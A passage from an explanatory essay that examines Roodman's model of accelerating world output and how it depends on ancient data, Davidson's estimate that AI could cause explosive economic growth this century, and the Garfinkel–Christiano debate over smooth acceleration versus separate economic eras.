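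| All figures raised | 166 | 189 | +14% |
| First raised, second lowered | 166 | 76 | −54% |

The last row, which is not one of Roodman's tests, applies the same adjustments in opposite directions. GWP then falls by more than half over a millennium in which it rises in his series. A more demanding test would draw a separate error for each date, refit the model, and repeat this many times.

Such errors could not remove the contrast between ancient and modern growth. GWP grew by an average of 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. Lowering the estimate for 10,000 BCE and raising the one for 1 CE by the full adjustment increases that average only to 0.06%, compared with 3% or more in recent decades. The errors could, however, change how the acceleration looks between those periods.

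Roodman also tried De Long's series, which infers income from population growth. That series stops in 2000, so he cut his own off there for comparison. Switching to De Long's series moved the median explosion year from 2031 to 2022 and B from 0.60 to 0.52. De Long started from much the same population figures, so the comparison mainly tests the income estimates.

The comparison also shows that the forecast explosion moved 16 years later as data were added. Roodman's own series gives a date of 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019.

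### Where the equation fits badly

When Roodman simulated thousands of histories from 10,000 BCE, actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This supports the model less than it seems to, because he had fitted the model to that same history and the simulated paths spread very widely. Comparing one period at a time is more informative, so the table compares the fitted equation's growth rate at the start of each period with average growth over the period.

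| Period | Equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 2019–2026 | 7.1% | 3.0% |

In the late nineteenth century, and again in the 1960s, growth was much faster than the equation implies. Since then it has stayed at roughly 3–4% a year, while the rate from the equation has kept climbing.

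Roodman ran a stricter version of this check by fitting the model only to the data before each observation. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths projected from 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four observations from 1990 to 2019 were all low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Their clustering suggests that the industrial revolution broke with the earlier pattern, and that growth since 1960 has not accelerated as the model predicts.

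One cause may be that the model has only one variable. It cannot represent population and income separately, although for most of history population grew while income barely changed. The same model gives a median explosion year of 2175 when fitted to population alone. It does badly when fitted to income per person, with the median path from 10,000 BCE exploding before 6600 BCE.

### Instability, not infinity

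Roodman treats infinity as a sign that the equation is being used outside the conditions in which it works. Real innovations take time to spread, so output would become very large but not infinite. People would also change how much they invest and consume as circumstances changed, which the model does not allow for. And production needs energy and natural resources, which are limited.

To explore that last point, he added natural resources to a simulated economy with several inputs. The resources renewed slowly, and economic activity used them up. Output accelerated as before, but the boom then exhausted the resources and output collapsed towards zero. A model can therefore reproduce accelerating growth without predicting that output will rise forever.

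Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. GWP might one day shoot up, most plausibly because of artificial intelligence, or it might plunge. He thinks the conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century gives too little weight to either possibility.

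## What did Tom Davidson conclude, and how far does it depend on the old data?

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether GWP growth will exceed 30% a year by 2100, which he calls explosive growth. At that rate world output doubles every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at 3%. A colleague at Open Philanthropy had estimated that AI capable of causing such growth would probably arrive this century. Davidson examined whether economics gave good reason to dismiss the idea and concluded that it didn't. He finds both explosive growth and stagnation plausible but far from certain.

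In the main text Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%. An appendix gives fuller estimates, for growth in GWP per person:

| Outcome | Growth of GWP per person | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive | Above 30% for more than 10 years, starting before 2100 | about 30% |
| Much faster than now | Above 5% for more than 20 years, starting before 2100, but never explosive | about 8% |
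| Similar to now | Average of 1.5–5% | about 25% |
| Slower | Average below 1.5% | about 40% |

The total is slightly over 100% because of rounding. Davidson says the numbers are not robust, and that on another day his figure for explosive growth might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

### Three readings of the past

Davidson calls the first reading the standard story. Income per person in the United States, which economists use to represent the frontier, has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, with no sign of speeding up. Extending that trend to 2100, with a little added for population growth and for poorer countries catching up, gives growth far below 30%. In a 2018 survey by Peter Christensen and colleagues, economists expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100. None gave more than a 10% chance that the average would exceed 6%. But the survey showed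 them growth rates only for 1900–2000, and they rated their own expertise at an average of six out of ten.

The explosive growth story starts from Roodman's series instead. In that series, growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500, so a third might take only decades.

One economist who reviewed the report objected that these ratios are misleading. Ancient growth was so close to zero that a small error in estimating it changes the ratio enormously. The rise of about three percentage points is much better established, and nothing in the record resembles a rise of 27 points. Davidson replies to objections of this kind that people in 1750 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks 30% growth is impossible, but it doesn't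 show that 30% is likely.

A third reading, the ignorance story, is that neither extrapolation can be trusted. Growth has risen greatly before, for reasons nobody fully understands, so it might rise again. Davidson thinks this view is reasonable, but he puts more weight on a particular explanation of why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating.

### The loop between output, people and ideas

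The explanation is Kremer's feedback loop, in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas. Growth economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people can invest output in building them. On this theory, labour was accumulable too until the late nineteenth century.

Growth accelerates because of increasing returns, where doubling every input more than doubles output, as in Roodman's example. This happens because an idea doesn't run out when more people use it. A second identical factory and workforce can double production with the same designs, so improving the designs as well more than doubles it.

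In an invented economy, output equals technology multiplied by the number of workers. Technology starts at 1 and the workforce at 100, so output starts at 100. In each period, technology rises by 0.1 for every 100 units of output. The table shows what happens if the workforce also grows by one worker for every ten units of output, and what happens if it stays at 100.

| Period | Output if workers grow with output | Output if workers stay at 100 |
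|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 121 (+21%) | 110 (+10%) |
| 2 | 149 (+23%) | 121 (+10%) |
| 3 | 188 (+26%) | 133 (+10%) |
| 4 | 243 (+29%) | 146 (+10%) |

From about 1880, birth rates in the richest countries fell as incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. More output then made people richer instead of leading to more workers. Economic growth in these countries stopped accelerating soon afterwards.

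The example leaves out the growing difficulty of research, which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated from American data in 2020. Their central estimate implies that each time technology doubles, the next 1% gain takes nearly nine times as much research. If that is right, economic growth stayed steady in the twentieth century only because the number of researchers kept rising, and it will slow as population growth slows. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth, which is why he estimates that slow growth is the most likely outcome.

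### What AI would change

If AI could do people's work, a society could again use its output to increase its supply of labour, by building more AI systems. Those systems would produce more ideas, which would raise output further. Davidson illustrates this with imaginary robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person.

Growth would accelerate only if the number of workers grew fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research. In Kremer's model, that depends on how much production relies on fixed inputs such as land. If these account for a fifth of output, doubling technology allows 32 times as many workers, well above the ninefold increase needed to offset the rising difficulty. If they account for a third, which Kremer used as a high estimate, it allows only eight times as many, and growth doesn't accelerate. Davidson considers the lower values plausible, so he expects growth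 to accelerate.

Davidson also has an argument that doesn't use ancient history. In standard models of modern growth, machines need workers to operate them, so adding more laptops eventually achieves nothing. He changed these models so that machines could replace workers, and most of the changed models gave explosive growth with plausible parameter values. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, replacing all labour with computers whose productivity doubles every two years raises growth from 4.3% to 45% a year.

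These results depend on automating nearly everything. In a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, the tasks that remain hard to automate limit the growth of the whole economy. Farming shows how this can happen. It became much more productive, but people wanted only so much food, so it shrank to a small share of GDP, and further gains in farming now add little to total output.

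A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that all tasks matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them, a measure of how easily one can replace another, is two-thirds. Making half of the tasks infinitely productive would multiply output by only four. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply it by 14, which on these assumptions requires automating nearly three-quarters of all tasks. Davidson accepts that a few tasks that are hard to automate might prevent explosive growth, but replies that AI may eventually automate those too, or that businesses may reorganise their work to do without them.

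Modern data gave little sign of an approaching acceleration when Davidson wrote. William Nordhaus had devised seven tests for such an acceleration and applied them to American data up to 2014. Five suggested that the economy was not heading towards explosive growth, and the other two suggested that it might get there around 2100. Davidson therefore lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but not his probability for the second half of the century.

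### Problems with extending Roodman's curve

Davidson's main criticism of Roodman's extrapolation is that it assumes output still limits population. The equation is based on a loop in which more output supports more people, who in turn raise output. That loop broke in rich countries around 1880, which helps explain why the equation overestimates modern growth. Davidson would trust the equation only if AI allowed growing output to increase the supply of labour again. The equation therefore can't be used to predict when such AI will arrive.

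He also objects that the equation puts growth in 2020 at 7%, when the average over the previous 20 years was about 3.5%. This matters a lot because growth rises slowly at first. With Roodman's estimate of B and no random shocks, growth takes about 20 years to reach 30% from 7%, but about 46 years from 3.5%.

Davidson built a variant that starts from actual growth. He divided history into periods in which GWP rose by 60%, and calculated how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To project growth, he picked one of these past changes at random, applied it to the current growth rate, and repeated the process. He made recent changes more likely to be picked, because conditions then were more like today's. The variant moved the median year for explosive growth from 2043 to 2093. It gives a 10% chance of such growth by 2036 and about a 15% chance that it never happens.

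He then refitted both models without the oldest figures. The table gives the median year in which growth first exceeds 30%:

| Data begin in | Roodman's model | Davidson's variant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

Dropping everything before 1 CE makes little difference. Dropping the first millennium as well delays Roodman's date by 40 years, and both dates fall after 2100 if the data begin in 1600. Roodman's model is a poor fit for series that start in 1300 or later, so small changes in method could move those dates by decades. With data only from 1950 onwards, models of this type usually imply that growth will slow. Extrapolation must therefore include figures from before 1600 to make explosive growth this century more likely than not.

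Davidson also fitted Roodman's model only to data from before 1600. B fell from 0.55 to 0.18, and the median year for explosive growth moved to 2951. But when he started that series in 5000 BCE instead of 10,000 BCE, B rose to 0.50. The estimated acceleration before 1600 therefore depends heavily on the single observation for 10,000 BCE, which combines a speculative population figure with an assumed income of $400.

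### Smooth acceleration or separate eras?

The feedback loop implies that growth sped up gradually over thousands of years. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence of this. He tested the claim that, from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. He concluded that a one-off change around the industrial revolution fits the data at least as well.

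Garfinkel argues that the old numbers are close to worthless. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in an earlier book. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used, including radiocarbon dates, which some researchers treat as a rough guide to population. The datasets he considered best grounded were, if anything, weak evidence against smooth acceleration.

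He also fitted an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700 and got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean no acceleration, but also values close to Roodman's 0.55 for GWP, so fairly strong acceleration can't be ruled out either.

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to use, but disagreed about what follows. He argued that removing them takes away one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, but also one of the main pieces against it, since growth in that period was slower than a smooth curve implies. He added that a theory with three separate eras should fit the data better because it has more adjustable numbers, yet it fits the period after 1500 badly.

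Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries could account for growth after 1500. Crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, also raised population in those years, and he sees their arrival as something of a fluke. He also expected separate eras because foragers on the move could not accumulate much capital, and farming societies got most of their energy from plants and animals, while modern economies have fossil fuels and organised research. He came to think the two views were about equally plausible. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, slightly favours accelerating growth, calling the old data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with it.

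Davidson accepts that true growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, which would undermine the evidence for the loop. He still thinks the loop was important, partly because of a comparison by Kremer that doesn't use world output. Rising seas separated Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island about 10,000 years ago. By 1500, the five regions ranked in the same order by level of technology as by initial population. If the two were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. But Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate, so population need not be the cause.

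A history of separate eras doesn't rule out explosive growth. In 2000, Hanson divided the past into foraging, farming and industrial eras, each with a higher steady growth rate than the one before. He used the earlier transitions to tentatively predict another by 2100, after which the world economy would double every two weeks or faster. In his preferred model, growth rises to about 12% a year even without a new era, because the industrial transition is still incomplete. Davidson doubts that anyone can find a pattern in so few transitions, but he points out that anyone who accepts that they happened has to explain why there won't be another.

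### Where the old figures enter Davidson's estimate

Only the old figures can show whether growth accelerated before 1500. Davidson's other main claims rest on newer evidence or on theory: birth rates have fallen since 1880, research has become harder, and growth models behave differently when machines can replace workers. His 30% estimate combines three judgements:

| Step | Davidson's estimate | Basis |
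|---|---|---|
| By 2080, AI can do any job that a top worker could do remotely | 45% | A survey of AI researchers, a forecast based on computing costs, and comparisons with past technologies |
| Such AI tends to cause explosive growth | 80% | Growth models, favoured partly because they explain long-run growth |
| No unforeseen obstacle prevents it | 75% | His own judgement, after little research |

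Multiplying the three gives 27%. Davidson adds a 2% chance of explosive growth if such AI does not arrive, which brings the total to about 28%, or 30% after rounding.

Figures from before 1500 affect only part of the second step. Davidson began by giving 80% weight to theories in which ideas drive growth, because they explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1900. He raised this to 90% because several other models also produce explosive growth, then cut it back to 80% because all the models might fail in such new conditions. A reader who thinks the old data worthless might halve that 80%, which would lower the total to about 15%, still above the 10% in his main text.

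The estimate for AI has just as much influence on the result. It dates from 2021, and AI has advanced quickly since then. Doubling the estimate for the first step to 90%, without changing the others, would raise the total to 54%.
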